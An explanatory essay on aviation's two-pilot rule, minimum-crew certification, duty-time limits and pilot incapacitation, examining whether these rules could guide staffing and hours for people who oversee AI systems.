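# Second pilots and duty-time limits in aviation as a model for human oversight of automated systems

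## The two-pilot rule, duty limits and the idea of borrowing them

An airliner carries at least two qualified pilots, and aviation law limits the hours they may work. The rules exist because even a skilled pilot can fall ill, make a mistake or grow tired, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight while someone fixes the problem. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently looked to aviation for ideas because airlines have decades of experience with the same problem: a machine does most of the work, and a person has to notice when it goes wrong. One idea is to apply the pilots' rules to the people who supervise AI.

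### The two pilots and the autopilot

Every airline flight has a pilot in command, usually the captain. US regulations define this as the person with "final authority and responsibility for the operation and safety of the flight" (eCFR). The other pilot is the second in command, usually the first officer, who assists the captain and takes over if the captain cannot continue. The first officer is not a trainee, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, expects every pilot in the crew to be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand (*Flightpath Management*, the FAA's 2022 guidance to airlines).

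At any given moment, one pilot is the pilot flying, who controls the flight path, and the other is the pilot monitoring. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) defines the pilot monitoring as the one who watches the aircraft's state and systems, calls out any deviation and intervenes if necessary. Either pilot may hold either role regardless of rank, so a captain can spend a whole flight monitoring while the first officer flies. They can also swap roles mid-flight, with one handing over control aloud and the other accepting it aloud. The industry used to call the monitoring pilot the "pilot not flying". In 2003 the FAA favoured the newer name, reasoning that it makes more sense to describe pilots by what they are doing, and a later recommendation to the FAA repeats this reasoning.

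An autopilot controls an aircraft's pitch (nose up or down), roll (banking of the wings) and yaw (nose left or right), as the FAA explained in the Federal Register (1997). A separate autothrottle sets engine power, and a flight management system computes the path and holds the route. Together, these systems can fly an airliner along a programmed route for hours, and many airliners can also land themselves. Automatic landing systems come with a maximum crosswind and other conditions, and pilots may not use them outside those limits, according to *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by clinicians and Lufthansa flight-safety staff.

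Pilots still have to agree altitude changes with controllers and decide whether to divert for a sick passenger. The equipment follows the instructions they enter, including wrong ones. The FAA cites one sample of such input and usage errors in which pilots failed to notice 44%. The crew of Asiana Flight 214, approaching San Francisco in 2013, relied on the autothrottle to hold their speed without realising they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air and crashed. FAA guidance therefore treats the pilot flying as the person controlling the aircraft whether the autopilot is on or off.

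### Certification, operating rules and duty rules

Three separate bodies of rules determine who sits in the cockpit and for how long. One of them, aircraft certification, sets the minimum flight crew, the smallest crew that may legally fly a given type of aircraft. The regulator decides this number when it approves the design, based mainly on the crew's workload.

Operating rules bind the airline. Section 121.385 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) forbids an airline to fly with fewer crew than the certified minimum. It separately requires at least two pilots, one of whom the airline must name as pilot in command. An airline can't meet these requirements by having one person do two licensed jobs at the same time. If a manufacturer won approval for an airliner that one pilot could fly, a US airline working under this rule would still have to put two on board.

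Some smaller commercial aircraft must fly with more pilots than their design requires. Under the eCFR's *Composition of flight crew*, a commercial operator needs a second in command if the aircraft has ten or more passenger seats, even if the certified minimum is one pilot. The general rule in the eCFR's *Second in command requirements* is looser and exempts types certified for a single pilot.

Duty rules limit how long pilots may work and how much rest they must have. The European Union sets them in its air operations regulation. *Fatigue Risk Management*, a page from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes them as minimum limits that each airline must supplement by managing its own crews' fatigue. The main US limits apply to flight time and to the flight duty period, which runs from when a pilot reports for a duty that includes flying until the aircraft is parked after the last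 flight.

Three kinds of rule apply to an ordinary morning flight from Chicago to Denver in a two-pilot jet. The regulator set the minimum crew years ago, when it certified the aircraft type. The operating rule applies when the airline assigns a captain and a first officer. If the first officer falls ill at the gate, the flight cannot leave with the captain alone, however rested the captain is and however good the autopilot. The duty rule limits how long the two pilots can work after reporting at 06:00. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the US limits, pilots who start between 05:00 and 19:59 may fly for up to nine hours. A separate limit caps the whole duty period at between nine and fourteen hours, depending on the start time and the number of flights. A thunderstorm that keeps the aircraft at the gate all morning uses up much of the duty period but none of the flight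 time. If the same crew had reported at 01:00, they would have been limited to eight hours of flying and nine hours of duty.

The three sets of rules also interact. On a flight too long for one pair of pilots, the airline adds more so they can take turns resting. Manufacturers and airlines have an interest in changing that arrangement. One proposal, extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), would leave a single pilot at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps.

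### The hazards behind the rules

Between them the rules address five hazards.

- Incapacitation: a pilot may lose the ability to do the job, suddenly through a heart attack or gradually through a lack of oxygen that a colleague may notice first.
- Error: a pilot may misread an instrument or enter a wrong figure, and a second pilot can catch it by a cross-check, an independent look at the same action or reading.
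- Overload: an emergency may produce more work than one person can handle.
- Fatigue: a pilot who has worked too long, or through the night, becomes slower and less reliable.
- Deliberate harm: a pilot may try to crash the aircraft, and a second person in the cockpit is someone who can resist or raise the alarm.

Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* describes a case of overload. In 2010, an engine exploded on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, and the debris damaged fuel tanks and cut hundreds of cables. The automation then produced a large amount of advice, some of it meaningless and some dangerous, such as a suggestion to pump fuel from sound tanks into damaged ones. The crew landed safely, but they had to work out which messages to ignore while flying the aircraft.

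A second pilot helps directly with four of the hazards but much less with fatigue, because two people who started work at the same time tend to get tired at the same time. Limits on hours address fatigue. Before the current US limits took effect, crews could effectively work up to 16 hours a day, according to an FAA statement reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. An employer who had people work in pairs without limiting their hours could end up with two exhausted people checking each other.

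### Human oversight and the proposal to borrow

Human oversight means assigning people to watch an automated system and to correct, override or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add two conditions that exclude much of what organisations call oversight. It must be deliberate, meaning that someone is explicitly given the job and trained for it, and it is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish oversight from control, use "supervision" for the two together, and warn that legal requirements for "human oversight" may lock in vague or inconsistent meanings.

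*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier research: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The overseer must be able to change what happens, know enough to see that a change is needed, be in a fit state to act, and want the right outcome. The match with the cockpit is fairly close. An incapacitated pilot has no causal power, a confused one lacks epistemic access, an exhausted one may lose self-control, and one who means harm has the wrong intentions.

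Legislators are already requiring human oversight, although researchers haven't agreed on the details. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In the United States, the Social Science Research Council describes bills with "human-in-the-loop" provisions, which keep a person involved in an automated decision, as a significant new trend that has continued into 2026. Htin objects in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that such laws require a human to be present without ensuring that the human is able to oversee anything. Pilots' rules do address some of that ability, by specifying how many people are needed, what qualifications they must have and how long they may work.

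The proposal examined here is that organisations that rely on people to supervise automated or AI systems should have them work in pairs, require both to be qualified, and limit their hours, as airlines must with pilots. An airline pilot writing in Fortune (2024) included all three requirements in the phrase "two rested, highly trained and qualified pilots", but was arguing against taking pilots out of cockpits, not about AI supervision in other fields.

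### Who has borrowed what

Few people have proposed applying the full set of these rules to AI. *Agentic Coding Needs an Air Traffic Control Shift Model* (Schwab, 2026) comes closest. It is a consultant's essay about coding agents, which are AI programs that write and change software with little step-by-step direction. For high-risk output, Schwab wants two accountable people to supervise together in a single window of about two hours a day. They would stick to one subject, accept no interruptions, and leave notes on unresolved risks for the next session. They would stop on time even when the work was going well, and consequential changes would wait.

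Schwab supports the idea with fatigue rules for pilots and air traffic controllers and with a personal account of exhaustion after running several agents at once. The two-hour figure doesn't follow from either, and Schwab gives no other evidence for it. Two hours is far shorter than the eight or nine hours US airline pilots are allowed to fly.

Other writers have borrowed aviation's concern with qualifications and skill. Joe Garvin, in the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022), suggested licences for AI's builders and operators, and training modelled on crew resource management, the teamwork training that airlines adopted after accidents in which crews failed to speak up or listen. Ong and colleagues want doctors to keep practising without AI and to rehearse AI failures in simulators, as pilots rehearse emergencies. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic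 surgery* draws the same lesson from FAA advice on hand-flying. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* extends the lesson to whole institutions and asks whether each could run for 72 hours without AI.

A third group draws on aviation's institutions rather than its cockpit rules. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes an AI body modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which US airlines, unions and government agencies have pooled safety data since 1997. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up an argument for separating incident reports from legal liability and having an independent authority investigate. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) proposes applying aviation's certification standards to the documents that govern an AI system's behaviour, while conceding that the standards cannot be transferred to the AI systems themselves.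 These proposals may be good advice, but they don't support pairing supervisors or capping their hours.

The popular phrase "AI copilot" puts the machine in the second seat, where the proposal under test puts a person. Sellen and Horvitz, in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* in Communications of the ACM, defend the phrase as describing a machine that helps and backs up a human who stays in charge. Ong and colleagues likewise cast the clinician as pilot in command with a "digital copilot". The phrase also understates the role of real first officers, who may be flying while the captain monitors. In its guidance, the FAA tells airlines to set conditions under which the monitoring pilot takes control, for example after two challenges without a correction.

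Sellen and Horvitz's account of aviation history is less encouraging than their metaphor. People are poor at watching for rare events, struggle to take over at short notice, lose skills they no longer use, and fall into automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output or lack of alerts instead of checking other evidence. Airlines had these problems even with two pilots in the cockpit. Ong and colleagues offer the comparison as a source of principles, not a blueprint, because patients vary far more than aircraft do and healthcare lacks aviation's central, well-funded safety institutions.

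### Flying the aircraft and reviewing the result

A pilot operates the aircraft and supervises its automation at the same time and from the same seat. The FAA advises pilots to keep "mentally flying" even when the autopilot is engaged, so they know the current situation if they need to take over.

Some AI overseers work in much this way. Gaube and colleagues note that one person can be both "user" and "overseer", and give the example of a radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool, overrides its mistakes and reports any pattern in them. Many other overseers only review. A senior radiologist who audits other people's AI-assisted diagnoses, or an official who signs off a recommendation, did not do the original work and may see little beyond the result.

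That leaves the reviewer with less information than a pilot who has been flying the route, and often with less recent practice at the task, but usually with more time. If a reviewer of loan applications falls ill, the application can wait for a colleague, so the main reason to have a second reviewer is to catch errors. But a second reviewer can also make it less clear who is answerable. Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring system with two designated overseers, found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them, and concluded that the two needed more clearly defined roles.

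## How regulators decide how many pilots an aircraft needs

The US certification rule for large airliners, section 25.1523 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a minimum flight crew "sufficient for safe operation" but does not set a number. The decision must take into account the workload on each crew member, how easily the right person can reach and operate the controls, and the kind of operation the aircraft will be used for. Europe's equivalent, EASA's *CS 25.1523 Minimum flight crew*, is almost identical. EASA adds that manufacturers should state how many crew members the aircraft needs, which ones, and whether someone must stay at a particular station throughout.

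### What counts as workload

The criteria are in *Appendix D to Part 25* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1965. It divides the crew's work into six functions:

- controlling the flight path
- avoiding collisions
- navigating
- communicating
- operating and monitoring the engines and other systems
- making command decisions, such as whether to divert.

The regulator considers ten workload factors. Some concern whether the crew can reach the controls and notice the warnings, whether a warning points them to the right response, and how much monitoring the fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems need en route. Others concern the number, urgency and complexity of procedures, and how long the crew must concentrate, both in normal flight and while diagnosing a fault. The regulator also considers tasks that take a crew member away from their seat, and emergencies that could lead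 to further emergencies.

Automation is one of the ten factors in the appendix, but it counts only where systems isolate a failure by themselves, so that the crew don't have to act to keep hydraulic or electrical power. The last factor, incapacitation, counts only where an operating rule already requires two pilots.

The regulator assumes that the aircraft will operate under instrument flight rules (IFR), which allow flight in cloud, unless the manufacturer asks for a more limited approval. EASA lets the minimum crew differ between kinds of operation.

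### How a manufacturer shows that the crew is large enough

The manufacturer proposes the crew size, and the cockpit design usually fixes it from the outset. The regulator then tests the proposal. In the FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), which describes one acceptable way to comply, an early step is time-line analysis. Analysts pick stretches of flight in which time is short, list what each pilot has to do, and calculate:

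workload = time needed for the tasks ÷ time available

A pilot who has 60 seconds before a turn, and needs 45 of them for control movements, radio calls and data entry, has a workload of 75%. The FAA sets no threshold for acceptable workload and warns that these figures have no absolute meaning. It uses them to find the busiest moments, which it can then test further and compare with the same moments in aircraft already in service. Most manufacturers argue that a new cockpit is acceptable because it resembles an older one with a good record. The FAA acknowledges that this comparison is less useful when a design significantly changes the automation or the pilots' duties.

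Regulators make the final decision only after test flights. The FAA strongly recommends that the crews include airline pilots who fly similar aircraft, as well as test pilots. They fly through busy airspace and bad weather, at night, and on schedules that include the longest permitted duty and the shortest permitted rest. The aircraft takes off with a combination of inoperative equipment that airlines may legally fly with, and the evaluators then simulate a further failure. If the operating rules require two pilots, one of them must also pretend to be incapacitated while the rest of the crew lands the aircraft.

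During certification tests, observers record errors and missed communications, and the pilots rate their workload on questionnaires. The certification team must then agree that properly trained pilots can do all the work. If the tests reveal a problem, the FAA expects the manufacturer to redesign a system or divide the tasks differently, so adding a crew member is not the usual remedy.

The procedure is structured, but the final decision still depends on the judgement of experienced people. It also deals better with workload than with pilot error. EASA found that rules such as CS 25.1523 came with little or no guidance on crew error, so it developed a separate rule, CS 25.1302, to address it.

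### Minimums that apply whatever the workload

Operating rules can require more pilots than the certificate does, as section 121.385 of the Code of Federal Regulations does for US airlines and the ten-seat rule does for smaller US commercial operators. Other minimums depend on the flying conditions, the engines or the weight:

- Under section 135.101 (2012), smaller US commercial operators also need a second in command whenever they carry passengers under IFR, although an approved autopilot can replace that second pilot in some cases.
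- European commercial operators flying under IFR or at night need two pilots in every turbojet, and in every turboprop with more than nine passenger seats. The wording here comes from the version that Britain kept after leaving the EU, the UK CAA's *ORO.FC.200 Composition of flight crew*.
- Britain has also set a minimum by weight. Harris (2023), in *Single-pilot airline operations*, quotes an order requiring two pilots on public transport flights in aircraft above 5,700 kg.

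The looser general US rule, section 91.531, covers all large aircraft (those over 12,500 pounds) but exempts types certified for a single pilot, so in practice it mostly enforces the minimum crew set by the aircraft's certificate. In September 2026, the FAA announced in its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* that it would stop letting pilots fly certain two-pilot Cessna jets alone.

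The HondaJet, a small business jet, shows the difference between the two kinds of rule. *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a study by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR for EASA, lists it among the jets that EASA has certified for one pilot if certain equipment, including the autopilot, is working. A company selling seats on the same jet in Europe would still need two pilots to fly it under instrument flight rules (IFR).

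The minimum number of pilots rises with the size of the aircraft because more people die if a larger one crashes. Rutten and colleagues give this as a main reason for requiring two pilots in large aircraft, which can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as small ones. Suppose a lone pilot is equally likely to collapse in a nine-seat aircraft and a 180-seat one, and that a collapse kills everyone on board. The larger aircraft then has twenty times as many expected passenger deaths per flight. A second pilot also costs less per passenger in a larger aircraft. Harris points out that operators of planned electric airliners would have to spread the cost of two pilots over only 19 seats.

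The ten-seat threshold is a convention, and regulators have used others. In 1931, US rules required a copilot only on transports with room for at least 15 passengers or weighing at least 15,000 pounds, and most passenger aircraft of the time flew with one pilot.

### From three crew to two

For decades many airliners also carried a flight engineer. Pan American began taking a mechanic on some flights in 1933 to make repairs in the air or at remote airfields, and the job grew to include controlling engine power and monitoring fuel. On later aircraft the engineer sat at a side-facing panel of switches and gauges.

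In 1948, after a series of accidents, US regulators required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified for a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. The first US jet airliners therefore had three crew, although military and foreign versions of these jets left out the third position. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight rule with the workload criteria in Appendix D. That year it also certified the Douglas DC-9, a twin-engine jet, for two pilots. Douglas had placed all the flight controls within either pilot's reach, put the indicators where both could see them, and simplified other systems.

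Pilots' unions fought the change to two-person crews. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 for two crew, but United Airlines, which received its first 737 in 1968, had to fly it with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Arbitrators in United's case accepted that two should eventually be enough, but thought a third would make the aircraft safer while it was new. Another arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to use two because it flew in fair weather and light traffic.

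The dispute reached a crisis after the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a larger and more automated DC-9, for two pilots in 1980. President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981, under an agreement with the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) that averted a walkout, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *For the record (4)* (1981). Its three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA test pilot and an Air Force general. They had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the next generation of jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767.

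ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third person could watch for other aircraft, take over tasks when the pilots were overloaded, and help if one of them collapsed. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had left the third person with too little to do, and that a bored crew member distracted the pilots. The pilots the task force met tended to trust the crew size they were used to.

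The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) examined 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate | Two crew | Three crew |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
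| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from the Boeing 747, whose accidents were mainly injuries in turbulence. Three-person crews did better in the last row. The task force concluded that the accident data did not show either crew size to be safer.

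Other evidence was mixed. In a voluntary reporting system, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews did. When three-person crews reported a near collision in which they had noticed the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person had seen it first in 37% of cases. But in 12 approach and landing accidents involving three-person crews, the third person had warned the pilot of a deviation only twice.

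The task force unanimously found two pilots safe for the DC-9-80 and said that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It thought two pilots could also safely fly the 757 and 767, subject to certification, and recommended relief crews on particularly long flights, such as those over eight hours.

McLucas and colleagues called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and inferred that two-person crews were "at least as safe". The data did not fully support that inference, because failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that there is none, especially when serious accidents are rare and the two groups fly different aircraft on different routes. The unions had asked for simulator trials of the same aircraft with both crew sizes. The task force refused because it doubted that any practical experiment could separate the effect of crew size from those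 of training, procedures and individual ability.

The case for two-person crews was still strong. Jets with two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures over more than 14 years, and if a third person had prevented many accidents, the difference would probably have been visible in a record that long.

### When automation justifies a smaller crew

The flight engineer's job disappeared because designers first removed or moved most of its tasks. But the tests measured some kinds of work better than others. The DC-9-80's new flight guidance computers reduced how many actions pilots had to take, but two airline pilots testified that crews still had to monitor the system. Douglas conceded that time-line analysis left out mental workload.

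The unions also pointed out that airlines could fly an aircraft with some of its automation broken, including the equipment that had justified the smaller crew. The task force was satisfied with the DC-9-80 on this point but recommended that future certification tests include combinations of failed equipment. The FAA's 1993 guidance includes such combinations.

In 1981 there was a long record of two-person jets only because airlines had been flying them since the mid-1960s. Whoever removes a person first has no such record. United's arbitrators dealt with this by keeping the third person for an introductory period, which is slower and more expensive but leaves someone in place if the predictions are wrong.

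Removing the second pilot differs from removing the flight engineer because it leaves the remaining pilot without a colleague who can fly the aircraft. The FAA noted in 1993 that its certification standards did not specifically rule out a single-pilot airliner, but that it had been reluctant to approve one because of what would happen if the pilot collapsed.

### Using the method outside aviation

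The certification method can be reduced to three steps: listing the tasks, measuring the workload in the worst credible case, and then setting the staffing. Suppose a bank's staff review payments that an AI system has flagged as possible fraud. On an ordinary day, the system flags ten payments an hour and each takes four minutes to check, so one reviewer can handle the 40 minutes of work per hour.

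Now suppose a faulty update triples the number of flags on the same day that the customer database fails, so each check takes eight minutes. The work rises to 240 minutes per hour, so the bank needs four reviewers with no time to spare, or five to cover for one going home ill. It could also redesign the job, as aircraft manufacturers do, or hold the payments until the next day. A bank that can safely wait needs fewer people than one that can't, but pilots can rarely wait.

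Two parts of the FAA's method would be hard to apply to AI oversight. Counting visible actions would miss much of an AI overseer's work, which is reading and judging. The FAA also relies heavily on comparison with a proven cockpit, and an organisation overseeing a new kind of AI system may have nothing comparable. It would have to rely more on realistic trials in which ordinary staff work full shifts and faults are introduced on purpose.

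The EU's AI Act requires oversight that is proportionate to the risk, by people with the necessary competence and authority, but it doesn't tell organisations to base staffing on measured workload. It does set a number for certain biometric identifications, which two people must verify. As with the two-pilot rule for airlines, that number stays the same however light the work is.

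## Cover for a pilot who cannot or should not fly

One reason to have two pilots is that one can take over if the other falls ill, so certification tests for two-pilot aircraft include one in which a pilot pretends to collapse. A pilot may also need to take over from one who is fit to fly but intends to crash. Having two pilots protects passengers very well against illness but much less well against a deliberate crash.

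*Flight Crew Incapacitation* (2012), a chapter of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) manual for aviation doctors, divides incapacitation into two kinds. Obvious incapacitation, such as a seizure, is immediately apparent to the rest of the crew. A subtly incapacitated pilot may look well and keep working, but perform below their normal standard, perhaps without knowing it.

### The 1% rule

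Aviation doctors have to decide whether a pilot can return to work after an illness such as a heart attack. Many use the "1% rule", under which a pilot is unfit for airline flying if their predicted risk of incapacitation is above 1% a year. Doctors developed the rule for heart disease in the early 1980s, according to *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots* (Evans, 2009), a presentation by ICAO's head of aviation medicine.

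The rule starts from a target of no more than one fatal accident, from any cause, in every 10 million flying hours. ICAO allots a tenth of that risk to human failure, and a tenth of the human share to medical incapacitation. Illness should therefore cause no more than one fatal accident per billion hours. A pilot with a 1% yearly risk meets that target in a two-pilot aircraft:

1/1,000,000 (risk per hour) × 1/10 (share of flight that is critical) × 1/100 (chance that the colleague fails to recover) = 1/1,000,000,000

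Each of the three figures rests on an assumption.

- **Risk per hour.** A year has 8,760 hours, which ICAO rounds to 10,000, so 1% a year is about one in a million per hour. This counts every hour of the year, including those on the ground. A pilot at the limit who flies 600 hours a year has about a 0.07% chance of becoming incapacitated in the air that year.
- **Critical share.** ICAO assumes a one-hour flight in which only the first and last three minutes are critical, and assumes that incapacitation is equally likely at any moment. It treats a collapse during the rest of the flight as harmless, because the other pilot has time to take over. This is cautious for long flights, which have the same six critical minutes spread over more hours.
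- **Failure to recover.** This figure comes from simulator tests that Chapman, the medical director of a British airline, reported in 1984. In about 800 of them, the pilot flying became subtly incapacitated at a critical moment and nothing else went wrong. The other pilot failed to prevent a crash about once in 400 times. ICAO chose the more pessimistic figure of one in 100 because the crews in the simulator could expect the event.

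Multiplied together, the last two figures give one in 1,000, so a pilot with a colleague can have a thousand times the medical risk acceptable in a pilot flying alone. To meet the same target, a lone airline pilot would need a yearly risk of about 0.001%. Probably no age group is that healthy. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024), another study from EASA's project on smaller crews, cites estimates of the risk of sudden and complete incapacitation. Simons and colleagues derived these estimates in 2019 from death rates and hospital admissions in the general population. Even the lowest estimate for pilots under 45 was slightly above one in a billion per hour. For pilots aged 55 to 64, the estimates ranged from 60 to about 1,000 in a billion per hour.

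European licensing rules also rely on the second pilot. Pilots aged 60 to 64 can fly commercially only as part of a multi-pilot crew, and some younger pilots with medical conditions may fly only with a qualified colleague. Without a second pilot, airlines would lose many experienced pilots.

The 1% rule helps make decisions consistent, but it's less exact than it looks. ICAO acknowledges that if both pilots are at the limit, the chance that one is incapacitated in a given hour is two in a million, and the accident risk would also double. Some experts have proposed a limit of 2% or more. Evans warns that many illnesses, especially psychiatric ones, can't be reduced to a percentage.

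### What happened on real flights

DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher (2004) made the best count of real cases in *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots*, a study for the FAA. They called pilots incapacitated if they could perform no flight duties, and impaired if they could still perform some. They found 39 incapacitations and 11 impairments on 47 flights between 1993 and 1998. US airlines flew about 85.7 million hours in that period, so the rate of incapacitation was 0.45 per million flight hours.

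Some later reports give a rate ten times too low. Rutten and colleagues state the correct rate in the body of their 2024 report, but their conclusion gives 0.45 per 10 million hours instead of 0.45 per million. They repeat the mistake in their 2025 report on single-pilot operations. The correct rate is still low. Each flight had at least two pilots, so the rate per pilot is less than a quarter of the one in a million that the 1% rule allows, although some cases probably went unreported.

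None of the 39 incapacitations caused an accident, although four of the pilots died of heart conditions and some of the flights came close to crashing. During one approach, a Boeing 737 first officer had a seizure, pushed the rudder pedal fully to the right and slumped over the controls. The aircraft was down to 1,000 feet above the ground before flight attendants could pull him away and the captain could regain control. On another flight, an Airbus captain having a stroke landed and then twice applied take-off power on the taxiway, and the first officer shut down the engines.

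The two accidents in the study both involved impaired pilots. In one, the captain misjudged an approach because he was wearing contact lenses that corrected one eye for distance and the other for reading, and the aircraft hit the approach lights. In the other, an exhausted crew crashed a cargo jet. DeJohn and colleagues suggest that a crewmate can respond to a dramatic collapse because it is obvious, whereas these pilots probably didn't realise how badly they were affected.

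Rutten and colleagues' 2025 report cites US accident data for 1980 to 1989, which the FAA published in 1993. On-demand commercial flying, such as charters, had 32 pilot incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Scheduled airline flying had 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time.

The contrast probably exaggerates the benefit of a second pilot. A lone pilot who felt ill and managed to land might never have appeared in accident data. The two groups also flew different aircraft, and the FAA figures don't include hours flown, so they can't be turned into rates.

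Airlines did less well in the 1960s. DeJohn and colleagues describe a review of 17 airline pilots who died on duty between 1961 and 1968, all of heart disease. Five of the deaths led to accidents that killed 148 people in total, and another five nearly led to accidents. A later researcher added 51 cases that had not led to accidents.

| Evidence | Incapacitations | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, no other failure | 800 | 2 |
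| Simulator, with another major failure | 500 | 8 |
| Airline flights, 1960s | 68 | 5 |
| US scheduled airlines, 1980–1989 | 51 | 0 |
| US airlines, 1993–1998 | 39 | 0 |

The 1960s figure is probably too high, because researchers were more likely to hear about deaths and other serious cases. But airlines also changed how they prepared crews. In the 1970s ICAO began requiring training for pilot incapacitation, which it credits with reducing the risk. The 1960s accidents suggest that a second pilot is a reliable backup only if airlines train pilots to take over.

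The two later groups contain 90 incapacitations and no accidents. This is consistent with ICAO's assumption that one in 1,000 incapacitations is fatal, but 90 cases are too few to confirm it. Even if one in 100 were fatal, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing no accidents in 90 cases.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A pilot can't take over until they notice that their colleague is in trouble. In a 1971 simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect a subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues' 2024 report gives the range as 30 seconds to four minutes. In ICAO's calculation, the critical period before landing lasts three minutes, so an average delay would use up half of it.

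A quarter of Harper's simulator sessions ended in a crash, compared with one in 400 in Chapman's simpler series. Chapman's pilots knew that a colleague would become incapacitated at some point, which probably made them respond faster. Some of Harper's crews insisted afterwards that they "wouldn't let it happen in a real airplane". If a quarter of real incapacitations in the critical period ended in a crash, a pilot at the 1% limit would pose 25 times the risk that ICAO intended. The real share is probably much lower because crews now train for incapacitation, but it is the least certain number in the calculation.

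Airlines use the two-communication rule to detect incapacitation sooner. Pilots should suspect incapacitation if a colleague twice fails to respond properly when spoken to. One failure is enough if there is also a significant deviation from the expected flight path or standard procedure. The routine callouts that pilots make during an approach therefore also test whether the other pilot is alert. Without them, a pilot who lost consciousness while sitting upright during an automatic approach might go unnoticed until they missed an expected action. Once the other pilot recognises the problem, they should control the aircraft, have the cabin crew look after the sick pilot, and then reorganise the work for landing.

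Subtle incapacitation seems to be much more common than collapse, but nobody knows how common. Rutten and colleagues surveyed pilots through European airlines and unions for a 2024 report and analysed 6,300 responses. On average, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague once every 435 flight hours, and taking control because of it once every 1,667 hours.

These figures are weak evidence of how often medical problems occur. The questionnaire did not define subtle incapacitation, and pilots who described a type of incapacitation or impairment mentioned fatigue most often, ahead of stomach illness. A few extremely high answers raised the averages. The respondents also reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague once every 10,000 hours, roughly 200 times the rate that DeJohn and colleagues found. Official records miss some cases, but probably not enough to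 explain such a large gap. The survey does suggest that pilots often judge a colleague to be less than fully fit, usually for reasons that no medical examination would predict.

### Why a second pilot is such a good spare

Two pilots rarely fall ill at the same time. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of incapacitation in a given hour, and the causes are unrelated, the chance that both are incapacitated in that hour is one in a trillion. Shared causes are therefore the main danger. DeJohn and colleagues found three flights on which more than one crew member was affected. The causes were a loss of cabin pressure, carbon dioxide from dry ice in the cargo, and fatigue. In 2005, a lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots of a Helios Airways Boeing 737, which crashed in Greece.

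Airlines can remove some causes that would incapacitate both pilots, and ICAO recommends that pilots eat separate meals for this reason. A second pilot is also better cover for illness than for error, because two healthy pilots with the same training and instruments can easily make the same mistake.

The second pilot has also heard the same instructions from controllers and already knows the aircraft's height, speed and route. A pilot who has been resting elsewhere needs a briefing before taking over. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes simulator trials in which crews found it hard to work together again after one pilot was called back early from a rest, because that pilot had just woken up and had lost track of the flight.

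The second pilot is qualified to fly the aircraft and has a full set of controls within reach, so they can usually take over within seconds of recognising the problem. A pilot with the same licence in the passenger cabin would be much less useful, particularly if the cockpit door was locked.

### When the pilot is the danger

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during the cruise. The first officer locked the door and deliberately flew the Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain was healthy and qualified to take over, but he was locked out by a door that airlines had reinforced to keep hijackers out.

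The 1% rule offers no protection against such an act. ICAO's calculation assumes that incapacitation happens at random, but a pilot who plans to crash can wait until their colleague leaves the cockpit. Medical screening is also less effective here. Rutten and colleagues reported in 2024 that examinations miss at least 50% of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide these problems for fear of losing their licences.

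Three days after the crash, EASA (2015) issued a temporary recommendation that airlines reassess the risks of a pilot leaving the cockpit, then keep at least two authorised people there at all times or take equivalent measures. The second person could be a flight attendant. US airlines already had a flight attendant step in when one of two pilots left the cockpit, and they still do, as Schlappig (2026) describes in *The Two Person Cockpit Rule Saves Lives*.

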